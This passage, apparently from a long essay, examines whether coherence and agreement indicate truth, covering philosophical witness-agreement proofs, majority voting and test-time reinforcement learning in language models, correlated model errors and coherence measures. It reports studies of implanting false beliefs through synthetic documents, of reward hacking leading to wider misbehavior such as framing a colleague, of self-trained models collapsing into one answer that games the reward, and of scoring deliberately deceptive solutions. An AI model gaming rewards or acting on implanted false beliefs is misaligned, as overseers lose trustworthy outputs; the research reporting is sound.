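In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide more evidence that the change is local. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up in a model's activations while it answered. A model fine-tuned on one false claim showed little sign of rejecting that claim but still rejected others. However, the training also made the model worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

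Their main experiment trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about up to 10,000 false claims. Before each document, a marked part of the prompt stated the claim. After training, they put new false claims in that part of the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the claim as the model's own knowledge was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The same parameters can therefore support many incompatible sets of beliefs, with the prompt selecting one. These beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary document training, especially when someone challenged them. Further training to stop the model from mentioning the prompt raised the scores but, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, also made them harder to trust.

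A belief can also pass most of these tests without replacing the old one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to behave badly in other ways, such as framing a colleague in a simulated workplace. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. If it really saw the practice as harmless, learning it should not have led to wider misbehavior. But after training on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

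Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents failed to break the existing association between reward hacking and bad behavior, and may have strengthened it. When they used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model did not already associate with it, later training did bring out those views. They tried to implant an attitude rather than a fact, so beliefs about baking temperatures might behave differently. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a coherent set of answers reveals everything the model has learned about a subject.

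These false systems all came from outside documents, not from a search for coherence. But the studies show that such a search would probably not remove them. If ICM used the model that believes in baking at 450 degrees to label questions about baking, the labels would probably agree with one another, and many would probably be wrong.

### Whether false systems score lower

Qiu and colleagues' reply to the isolation objection also applies to rival systems. A false system that conflicts with the training text, however consistent it is, should have a lower joint probability than the truth under the pretrained prior.

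This reply breaks the ties in CCS. Suppose a model answers 20 unrelated questions and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer to each. All 2²⁰ labelings, about a million, can reach a CCS loss of zero. But by joint probability, the correct labeling is 9²⁰ (more than 10¹⁹) times as probable as the labeling that reverses every answer. Most other labelings, including those based on the number of letters in each question, are also far less probable than the correct labeling.

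But the same multiplication counts against the correct labeling wherever the text favors an error. If the model gives the popular misconception 0.6 on each of 20 questions and the correct answer 0.4, the labeling with all 20 misconceptions is about 3,300 times as probable as the correct one, which is the least probable of the million possible labelings.

The implanted beliefs suggest which errors the prior resists. The models' belief in an inverse cube law, which contradicts a great deal of physics and astronomy, was fairly easy to dislodge, while their belief in a false report about a golfer's career, which contradicts a handful of articles, was much harder.

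TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat errors common in their training text. Farquhar and colleagues tried several methods on Chinchilla, and these did poorly on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt. They did better with a prompt to answer literally and avoid common myths, although the difference was less systematic in other models. This suggests that the pretrained model represented both the myths and the corrections, and that the wording influenced which the methods found. ICM scored 90.9 percent on the same questions, but its consistency rule leaked some of the answers, so the score is not good evidence for Qiu and colleagues' reply.

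There is a further problem when errors come as a package. Imagine that 70 percent of the relevant text comes from careful writers, who get each of 20 questions right with a probability of 0.9. The other 30 percent comes from followers of a doctrine that is wrong on all 20, and they give the doctrine's answer with a probability of 0.99. Taken singly, each correct answer has a probability of about 0.63, so a model that answered one question at a time would get them all right. The joint probabilities are different:

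correct labeling: 0.7 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.085

doctrine's labeling: 0.3 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.245

The doctrine scores higher because its followers are more predictable, and with these numbers it does so whenever there are nine or more questions. Prompting for careful answers could raise the careful writers' share to 95 percent, but the doctrine would still score higher with 31 or more questions. ICM's mutual predictability would favor the doctrine even if its followers had written only 1 percent of the text, just as it favored the rare mayonnaise pair.

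The numbers are invented, and real cases may favor the truth more. In arithmetic, people who calculate correctly all get the same answer, while people who make mistakes get many different ones, so the truth is the most predictable system available. Qiu and colleagues' reply depends on most subjects being like arithmetic. It is least convincing for political, religious and medical doctrines whose followers repeat the same answers and whose critics agree only that the doctrine is wrong.

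## Agreement among witnesses, samples and majority votes

Agreement among followers of a doctrine is weak evidence if they learned their answer from one another, but agreement among people who have never met seems much stronger. C. I. Lewis used such a case in 1946 to explain what coherence can do. Several witnesses, none very reliable, tell the same detailed story without having spoken to one another. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, but together they can make it highly probable, because a witness who was inventing a story could have told any of a very large number of other stories. Lewis compared a chance agreement among false witnesses to drawing the one white marble from a huge collection several times in a row.

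Lewis required each report to have some individual credibility, meaning that the report, taken alone, raises the probability of what it says at least slightly. Without that, he thought, no amount of agreement would help. BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example showed the opposite. If the witnesses are really independent, he argued, enough agreement eventually leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if they are all known to be habitual liars. If BonJour was right, agreement can make reports credible even when none of them has any credibility on its own, which weak foundationalists deny.

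### Worthless reports stay worthless together

Michael Huemer gave the first proof in Lewis's favor in 1997, for witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended it to witnesses who say different things that fit together. The simpler case has two witnesses who both report A. Write E₁ and E₂ for their reports. The proof makes two assumptions:

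no individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A)

conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged, the witness must be just as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true. So P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not A), and the same holds for E₂. Conditional independence lets us multiply:

P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) · P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | not A) · P(E₂ | not A) = P(E₁, E₂ | not A)

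The pair of reports is therefore as likely if A is false as if A is true, so Bayes' theorem gives P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). Adding more worthless reports doesn't change the probability of A.

In Olsson's version, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. These claims support each other. But if neither report depends on the facts, the probability that both claims are true does not change.

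Conditionally independent reports can still be related through the facts they describe. If Peter is fairly reliable, hearing him call Robert a criminal should make us expect Helen to mention a gun, because criminals are more likely to own one. Conditional independence rules out other connections between the reports, such as Peter repeating what Helen told him.

Odds make the effect of agreement easy to calculate. Let L be the probability of a report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For n conditionally independent reports with the same L,

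posterior odds = prior odds × Lⁿ

A claim with a prior probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. Five reports can then affect it very differently:

| Five agreeing reports | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, L = 2 | 1/9 × 2⁵ = 3.56 | 0.78 |
| Independent, L = 1 | 1/9 × 1⁵ = 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L = 2, but four witnesses copy the other one | 1/9 × 2 = 0.22 | 0.18 |

A copied report adds no support because the copier would have repeated the original whether or not it was true. A partly copied report adds some support, but less than an independent one. Agreement also adds nothing when a single report is completely reliable, since that report already settles the matter.

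### Replies on BonJour's behalf

Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them Smith. Twenty witnesses independently name Smith. If none of them has individual credibility, the probability that Smith is guilty is still 0.1. This can seem hard to believe, because the witnesses could have named any of the nine other suspects.

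Some of the surprise comes from assuming that each witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. Suppose that a truth-teller always names the guilty person and a liar picks one of the nine innocent people at random. If t is the chance that a witness is a truth-teller, and the witnesses' honesty is independent, then L = t ÷ [(1 − t)/9], or 9t/(1 − t):

| Chance that a witness is a truth-teller | L | Smith's guilt after one report | After five |
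|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.50 | over 0.999 |

A witness with an even chance of being honest is therefore quite informative. For a report to be worthless, the witness must be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Roche thinks that by reports without credibility BonJour meant reports that leave the claim with a probability of 0.5 or less. On that reading BonJour was right, because the witnesses in the middle row lie four times out of five, and five of them still make a strong case. But each of their reports, taken alone, doubles the probability of Smith's guilt, so Lewis's condition holds too.

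Olsson objects that this gives up what was supposed to distinguish BonJour from Lewis. Roche answers that coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, which is different from denying that it can be individually credible. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York but has no reason to think that he is clairvoyant. Norman's belief makes the claim more probable for anyone who knows about his gift, but coherentists consider the belief unjustified. This seems a fair defense of coherentism as a theory of justification. It does not help a developer, who wants correct answers and so needs the statistical connection that Lewis asked for.

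Huemer came to think that his proof had not refuted coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he replaces conditional independence with the weaker condition that, given one witness asserts A, the other is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. Two individually worthless reports can then together raise the probability of A. But it also follows that A becomes more probable if neither witness asserts it. To avoid this, Huemer redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not assert A.

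Huemer's new conditions are consistent, as a small example shows. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5. If A is true, both witnesses assert it 40 percent of the time, each alone asserts it 20 percent of the time, and neither does 20 percent of the time. If A is false, both assert it 20 percent of the time, each alone still asserts it 20 percent of the time, and neither does 40 percent of the time. When only one witness asserts A, its probability stays at 0.5, and when both do, it rises to 0.67. But someone who has heard one witness assert A, and has not yet heard from the other, should put it at 0.6. One report raises the probability in every such case, because the probability of A given that report is an average of its probability if the other witness agrees, which is higher than before, and its probability if the other doesn't, which is the same as before. Huemer's witnesses therefore have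 individual credibility in Lewis's sense. Huemer says he still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses Thagard's network of explanations instead of probability. A set of accepted claims scores a point for each explanatory link between two of its claims, and for each conflict between one of its claims and a rejected claim. With one witness, "she is reliable and right" and "she is unreliable and wrong" both explain the report and score 2 points each. With two agreeing witnesses, Poston adds as evidence that their reports match and that nobody has observed them in contact. The highest-scoring set, with 12 points, includes the claims that both witnesses are truthful and independent. Poston concludes that agreement can confirm a claim even though a single report does not.

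By the same rules, however, the set in which both witnesses are wrong and have colluded gets 11 points. The scores differ only because no contact between the witnesses was observed. Without that evidence the two sets tie, so agreement alone does not favor either one. The network also leaves out the possibility that both witnesses made the same mistake, because it allows misleading witnesses to agree only by colluding.

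Poston grants that some agreement is worthless, as when two witnesses each flip a coin to decide whether to report an event and both coins land heads. He argues that ordinary witnesses differ because their agreement is a reason to think them reliable. Probability theory can represent this too, as the ten suspects show, but only if the witnesses had some initial chance of being reliable, and that chance was high enough to outweigh the risk that they were lying. Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* quotes Poston as accepting that coherence cannot raise the probability of a belief unless the data have some initial probability. He thinks that merely believing something supplies that initial probability.

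*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2013) shows that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies also agree on incidental details. If two strangers both name Smith and both mention his green umbrella, their agreement about the umbrella is some evidence that they saw the same event. This exception doesn't cover bare answers such as "True" or "42", which contain no incidental details.

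### Many answers from one model

Several solutions from one language model can be treated like testimony from several witnesses. The model generates each word partly at random, so its solution to a mathematics problem may differ each time. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a developer samples many solutions and keeps the most common final answer, even if fewer than half of the solutions give it.

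The usual argument for this is the one for independent witnesses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for samples that are each right with probability p, where p is more than one half:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k that is at least N/2

If each sample is independently right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of 5 samples is right 68 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 samples about 98 percent. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

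When there are many possible answers, the correct one doesn't need half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 70 wrong answers, at 1 percent each. With 64 samples, the correct answer is almost certain to win. Now suppose instead that one wrong answer attracts 40 percent of the samples and the other 30 percent are scattered. The correct answer comes up just as often as before, but more voting makes things worse:

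| Number of samples | Chance that the correct answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 100 | about 11% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can fail. The sampled majority may differ from the answer the model would give most often in the long run, or that long-run answer may be wrong. Taking more samples makes only the first failure less likely.

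The proof requires answers that are independent given the facts, but random sampling only makes a model's answers independent given the model. The samples all come from the same parameters, the same training text and usually the same prompt. Sampling repeatedly is like asking one witness the same question many times. Variation in the answers may show how unsure the witness is, but the repetition adds no new evidence about the crime.

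The difference can be large. Suppose a model's more common answer is right on 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the model gives that answer in 90 percent of samples on every question. A single sample is then right 66 percent of the time. If five samples agree and we treat them as independent witnesses, each right 66 percent of the time, we calculate a 96.5 percent probability that their answer is right. The true figure is 70 percent, and a thousand more samples would not change it, because samples only show which answer the model favors.

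In practice, a model's sampled answers often agree more on questions it gets right, so the size of a majority can help indicate whether the answer is correct. That correlation gives a vote some individual credibility. The correlation comes from what the model has learned, and voting cannot guarantee that it holds on a new kind of question.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A developer can also use the vote as a training signal. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the very questions that it has to answer. It works as follows:

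1. Give the model a question without its answer and sample 64 solutions.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and treat the most common one as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each solution with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Take 32 of the solutions and adjust the model's parameters to make those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.
5. Repeat the process with the updated model, so that later votes come from a changed electorate.

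If 40 percent of the solutions match the majority, the average reward is 0.4. A matching solution's reward is then 0.6 above average, and any other solution's is 0.4 below. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the majority is right.

The gains on mathematics were nevertheless very large. The table shows the percentage accuracy of single responses before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, MATH-500 covers easier mathematics, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

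| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among its own answers to the MATH-500 questions, it did nearly as well on them as when they trained it with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others. Gains on GPQA were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse at it. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on AIME fell from 0.8 percent to zero.

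A model trained only to agree with its own majority votes can end up scoring higher than its original majority vote. On a set of competition problems called AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way ended with an average score more than 20 points above that original vote. Learning on one problem must have changed how the model answered others, so that the later votes were better than the early ones.

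Some of this improvement may have little to do with mathematical reasoning. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained 1.5B model scored 25.9 percent on the easiest problems and 22.3 percent on the hardest. A model held back mainly by a lack of mathematical ability should show a much bigger gap. Before training, the 1.5B model's answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and 624 after it. Training may have taught the model to finish its answers and state them properly, much as random examples in the prompt did in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests of ICM. After training it scored 71.2 percent on the easiest problems but 39.2 percent on the hardest, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites work in which gains came from spurious rewards, or from models having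 already seen the test questions, and concludes that the question of when training without labels works "remains unsettled".

#### Mostly correct rewards from mostly wrong labels

At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37 percent of the problems, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12, which appears in 5 percent of the samples, but the model's most common answer is 15, which appears in 17 percent. The method wrongly rewards the 15s and wrongly withholds a reward from the 12s. The other 78 percent of the samples are also wrong, and the method correctly gives them zero.

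This accuracy may be less reassuring than it looks, although Zuo and colleagues see it as a reason why the method works. In the example, most of the rewards are correct, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, so the training pushes the model toward 15. If a model is right 13 percent of the time, giving every answer a reward of zero would be 87 percent accurate and teach the model nothing. A better explanation might be that correct majorities reinforce methods that carry over to other problems, while scattered mistakes have less in common, but the accuracy figure does not test this.

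#### How a popular error grows

In the earlier case, 40 percent of samples gave one wrong answer and 30 percent gave the correct one. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 1.5, the wrong answer's share rises from 40 percent to 50, 60 and then 69 percent over three rounds, while the correct answer's share falls from 30 percent to 15. After ten rounds, the shares are about 97 percent and 1 percent. If the correct answer had started at 40 percent, its share would have grown in the same way.

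*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is true. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which rewarding a false but popular answer makes it more popular in the next round. It uses outside tools to check answers before the vote.

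*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote also discards information. A narrow majority produces the same label as a unanimous one, and every minority answer gets zero reward, even if it is correct. Using the full spread of answers could make training more cautious when the vote is close. It would not reveal that a large majority was wrong, since all the answers come from the same model.

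### From rising accuracy to one answer for everything

A model can raise its majority reward without getting any question right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method as Zuo and colleagues but trained for longer and on larger datasets. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested the model on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

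The model's peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy with each of the three training sets. With two of them, the peak matched that of training with correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked at about 75 percent of that level after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. It collapsed in a similar way when the model trained on the easier MATH problems for more than two passes through the data.

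The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behavior maximizes the reward, because if a model answers "1" to everything, all 32 solutions agree and each gets the maximum reward. This is extreme over-optimization, and a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought that training was going unusually well.

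Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause a collapse. The model soon gave nearly the same answer every time it saw a given problem, but different answers to different problems. Once all samples agree, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing more from them. Shafayat and colleagues think that a large dataset is less stable because new problems keep pushing the model toward agreement, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to achieve it. If so, the success of test-time training on small benchmarks is weak evidence that the method would work at scale.

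They tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same time on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to find the peak. They used 1 percent of DAPO, or about 174 problems.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted once on every problem, and the training used those votes throughout. Performance was similar to that of the changing votes but much more stable.
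- **Choosing easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model agreed with itself most. The model kept improving through three passes, and reached about the same accuracy as training with correct answers on the full dataset.

Only stopping early requires correct answers. Fixed labels prevent the model from matching the majority by changing the majority answer, but they also preserve every mistake in the original votes. Choosing problems by agreement works if answers with more agreement are more likely to be correct, but it would retain any mistake that the model makes consistently.

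### Rewarding confidence

Some methods dispense with voting and reward a model for being sure of what it writes. A common measure, self-certainty, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution over all V possible tokens:

self-certainty at one position = (1/V) Σ log[1 / (V · pⱼ)]

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. The score for a response is the average over its positions. If there were only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. The formula contains nothing about which token is right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a similar measure that uses only the most probable tokens.

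Training then resembles the majority method. The developer samples several responses to a question, scores the confidence of each, and makes those with above-average scores more probable. Unlike a majority reward, which stops rising when all the samples agree, self-certainty can keep increasing as the probabilities become more extreme. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little spread in the model's probabilities, has much the same effect in other methods.

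In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), rewards based on majority voting and self-certainty mostly failed in long training runs. Of the models compared, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specializes in mathematics, remained stable with majority voting, and even it collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. When the more general Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on science questions, the majority reward rose sharply before performance declined, and training with self-certainty collapsed completely. These are small models, and stronger ones may last longer because more of their confident answers are right. The results still suggest that the gains depend on a model's prior knowledge of the subject.

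The two rewards also damage a model differently. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares models before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. It reports that confidence and entropy rewards concentrated probability on a very small set of tokens, which also affected programming and general knowledge. After a collapse under majority voting, performance on those other tasks was about the same as before. The model had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the box that marks the final result, but its reasoning remained largely intact. A test of general abilities might therefore miss this kind of collapse.

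### Agreement between different models

If one model's samples share its biases, asking other models may help, because their developers, data and training differ and their mistakes might too. But most models have learned from much of the same public text, so a popular misconception can reach all of them without any model copying another. Poston's network does not represent this kind of agreement, in which witnesses make the same mistake without any contact with each other.

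*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, random choice would produce agreement 12.7 percent of the time, and every pair agreed more often than that. The same was true of 97.5 percent of pairs among 71 models on another leaderboard, HELM. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two Llama models that agreed on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong, one of which was built on a text-only relative of the other.

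More accurate models were also more correlated in their errors, even after accounting for shared characteristics such as the developer. This makes it less likely that adding only strong models to the panel would solve the problem. Part of the reason may be that strong models no longer make careless mistakes, which would be scattered, and mainly miss questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. The title of another 2025 paper states the consequence for supervision: *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

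*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one should have drawn about 23 percent of them. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. A few of these questions may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case the models were right. Identifying those questions requires the correct answer from another source, because the votes could look the same either way.

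*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, so voting failed to combine the models' strengths. However, a developer without the correct answers would not know which model was best, and the vote might still beat a model chosen at random.

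At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and the study concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. That may be too generous, because if every question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time. Knowing which model to believe is harder than having a correct answer somewhere among the 15.

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what correlation costs. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

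n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of panels of language models with almost that title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. For a claim with a prior probability of 0.1 and reports with an L of 2, nine independent judges would raise the probability to 0.98. Two would raise it only to 0.31. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because even an infinite number of them would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent votes.

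## Measures of coherence and whether any of them tracks truth

In witness testimony and majority voting, the answers all address the same question, so one can count how many agree. The answers in a labeling mostly address different questions and can support one another strongly, weakly or not at all, so a training score has to express the degree of support as a number. Philosophers have proposed several measures of this kind since the late 1990s and have tried to prove whether a higher value makes truth more likely. Some of these measures are almost the same as the scores that developers now maximize.

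### Four measures

The simplest measure is the probability that all the claims in a set are true together:

joint probability = P(A and B)

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, uses a crime to show why the probability that a set of claims is all true doesn't measure what people mean by coherence. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both say that Steve did it, the probability that both are right is 0.1. If one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James", both are right only if Steve is guilty, so the probability is again 0.1. Yet the first pair of witnesses agree completely, while the second pair agree only partly.

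Relative overlap, which David Glass and Olsson proposed separately in 2002, divides the joint probability by the probability that at least one claim is true:

relative overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It is 1 if the claims can only be true together and 0 if they exclude each other. In 1999, Tomoji Shogenji had divided by the joint probability that the claims would have if they were unrelated:

Shogenji's ratio = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

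A ratio of 1 means that neither claim affects the probability of the other. Higher values mean support and lower ones mean conflict.

| What the two witnesses say | Joint probability | Relative overlap | Shogenji's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "Steve" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Both say "Steve, Martin or David" | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |

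Overlap is 1 whenever witnesses agree completely, while Shogenji's ratio is higher when they agree on something more specific. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far claims agree and the ratio measures how striking their agreement is. The ratio also grows with the number of witnesses. If five witnesses name Steve, the ratio is 10,000, but the overlap is still 1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding a claim to a set can never increase the set's coherence as measured by overlap. By this measure, even a detective who discovers the motive that ties all the other evidence together has not made the case more coherent. A later version of the measure avoids this problem.

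Branden Fitelson's measure, from 2003, starts from how much each claim supports the other. It uses an older formula for the support that B gives A:

support = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] / [P(B | A) + P(B | not A)]

Support ranges from −1 to 1, and the coherence of two claims is the average of the support each gives the other. For larger sets, Fitelson also counts the support that groups of claims give one another, whereas C. I. Lewis considered only the support that each claim gets from all the rest. Fitelson's measure takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with every added claim, reaching about 10³⁰¹ for a labeling of 1,000 questions.

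Philosophers have not agreed on a measure of coherence. They mostly test candidates against intuitions about examples, and one psychological study found that two lesser-known measures matched people's judgments better than the established ones. Computer scientists have also used these measures to rate how well a list of keywords conveys a text's topic. Success at either task is evidence that a measure captures what seems coherent to people, but not that it tracks truth.

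### The same measures as training scores

For a model whose predictions obey the rules of probability, the coherence score of Qiu and colleagues is the logarithm of the joint probability, the candidate that philosophers reject first. They also use a second score, pointwise mutual information:

pointwise mutual information = log P(A and B) − log P(A) − log P(B)

This is the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio. ICM's mutual predictability adds log P(A | B) to log P(B | A), and for two answers that equals the sum of the other two scores:

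mutual predictability = log P(A and B) + log(Shogenji's ratio)

ICM therefore rewards a pair of answers partly for being plausible and partly for supporting each other.

These scores can disagree badly. Imagine asking a model what caused a plane crash and what the investigators did with the wreckage. Most sources blame engine failure and say the investigators stored the wreckage. Some blame pilot error, and some say the wreckage went back to the airline. One source in a hundred says a missile hit the plane and the investigators secretly destroyed the wreckage, and no other source gives either answer. The probabilities are invented.

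| Answers | Joint probability | Relative overlap | Shogenji's ratio | Fitelson's measure | Mutual predictability, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure, stored | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.64 |
| Engine failure, returned | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.83 | −0.20 | −3.00 |
| Pilot error, stored | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.83 | −0.20 | −3.00 |
| Pilot error, returned | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.56 | 0.31 | −2.83 |
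| Missile, destroyed | 0.01 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

Engine failure and storing the wreckage each have a total probability of 0.75, so Shogenji's ratio for the mainstream pair is 0.6/(0.75 × 0.75), or 1.07. For the conspiracy pair it is 0.01/(0.01 × 0.01), or 100. Each mainstream answer has a probability of 0.8 given the other, which is a surprisal of 0.32 bits, while each conspiracy answer is certain given the other and has a surprisal of zero. Only joint probability ranks the mainstream pair higher, at 0.6 against 0.01.

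The other measures correctly rank the conspiracy as the most coherent story available, because a missile would explain why someone destroyed the wreckage. Its scores would be just as high if the rare source were the one expert who had got it right.

The table covers only two questions, however, so it is little guide to how the scores behave on a large dataset. Mutual predictability favors the conspiracy because its answers never occur with any others, and small changes can reverse this. Suppose that each conspiracy answer also occurs 1 percent of the time with the mainstream answer to the other question, and that the mainstream pair occurs correspondingly less often. The conspiracy's mutual predictability then drops to −2 bits, below the mainstream pair's −0.7. Shogenji's ratio still favors the conspiracy, by 25 to about 1.

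The number of questions also matters. The conspiracy's rarity lowers its joint probability only once, as with the doctrine whose followers all repeat the same answers. If each further mainstream answer lowers the log probability of the mainstream set by 0.32 bits, the conspiracy also has the higher joint probability once there are 21 questions. If mainstream sources are more consistent, so that each further answer has a probability of 0.99 given the others, this takes more than 400 questions. On a large set of questions, joint probability and ICM's score could therefore both be higher for the conspiracy.

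### What the deceptive solutions tested

One experiment used a tiny model to score GPT-5's solutions to mathematics problems by pointwise mutual information, so it tested Shogenji's ratio. The honest solutions scored higher than the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues think this is because a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, and so fits poorly with solutions to related problems.

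The result comes partly from how mutual information is calculated. It is the log probability of the solutions scored together minus the total when they are scored separately. The deceptive solutions had higher separate probabilities, so they would have had lower mutual information even if both groups had been equally probable as a whole. Suppose a group of honest solutions has a total log probability of −1,000 bits when scored separately and −800 when scored together, while a deceptive group has −900 and −750. The honest group has more mutual information, 200 bits compared with 150, but the deceptive group is more probable as a whole. Qiu and colleagues plot the separate probabilities and the mutual information but not the joint probability, so the experiment doesn't show that the score they recommend for training would have picked the honest solutions.

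They call the separate probabilities "LLM-as-a-judge", a term that usually means asking a model for a verdict. A model this small might have done badly at that too, but they did not compare the two methods. They acknowledge that GPT-5 wrote its wrong solutions on request, and that deception that occurs naturally or is learned in training might look different. Correct solutions to similar problems probably also share a method, while invented mistakes vary. A model that made the same mistake every time might get a high score.

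Still, a model that probably could not follow the mathematics gave a useful signal by comparing solutions. But a model in training, unlike GPT-5 here, would have an incentive to make its solutions resemble one another. Repeating the same sentences in all of them would also increase their mutual information.

### Tweety the penguin

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be true. People often make a set more coherent by adding a belief that explains the others. But unless the new belief already follows from the others, it is another chance to be wrong, so the larger set is less probable.

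The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, and the three claims together make sense.

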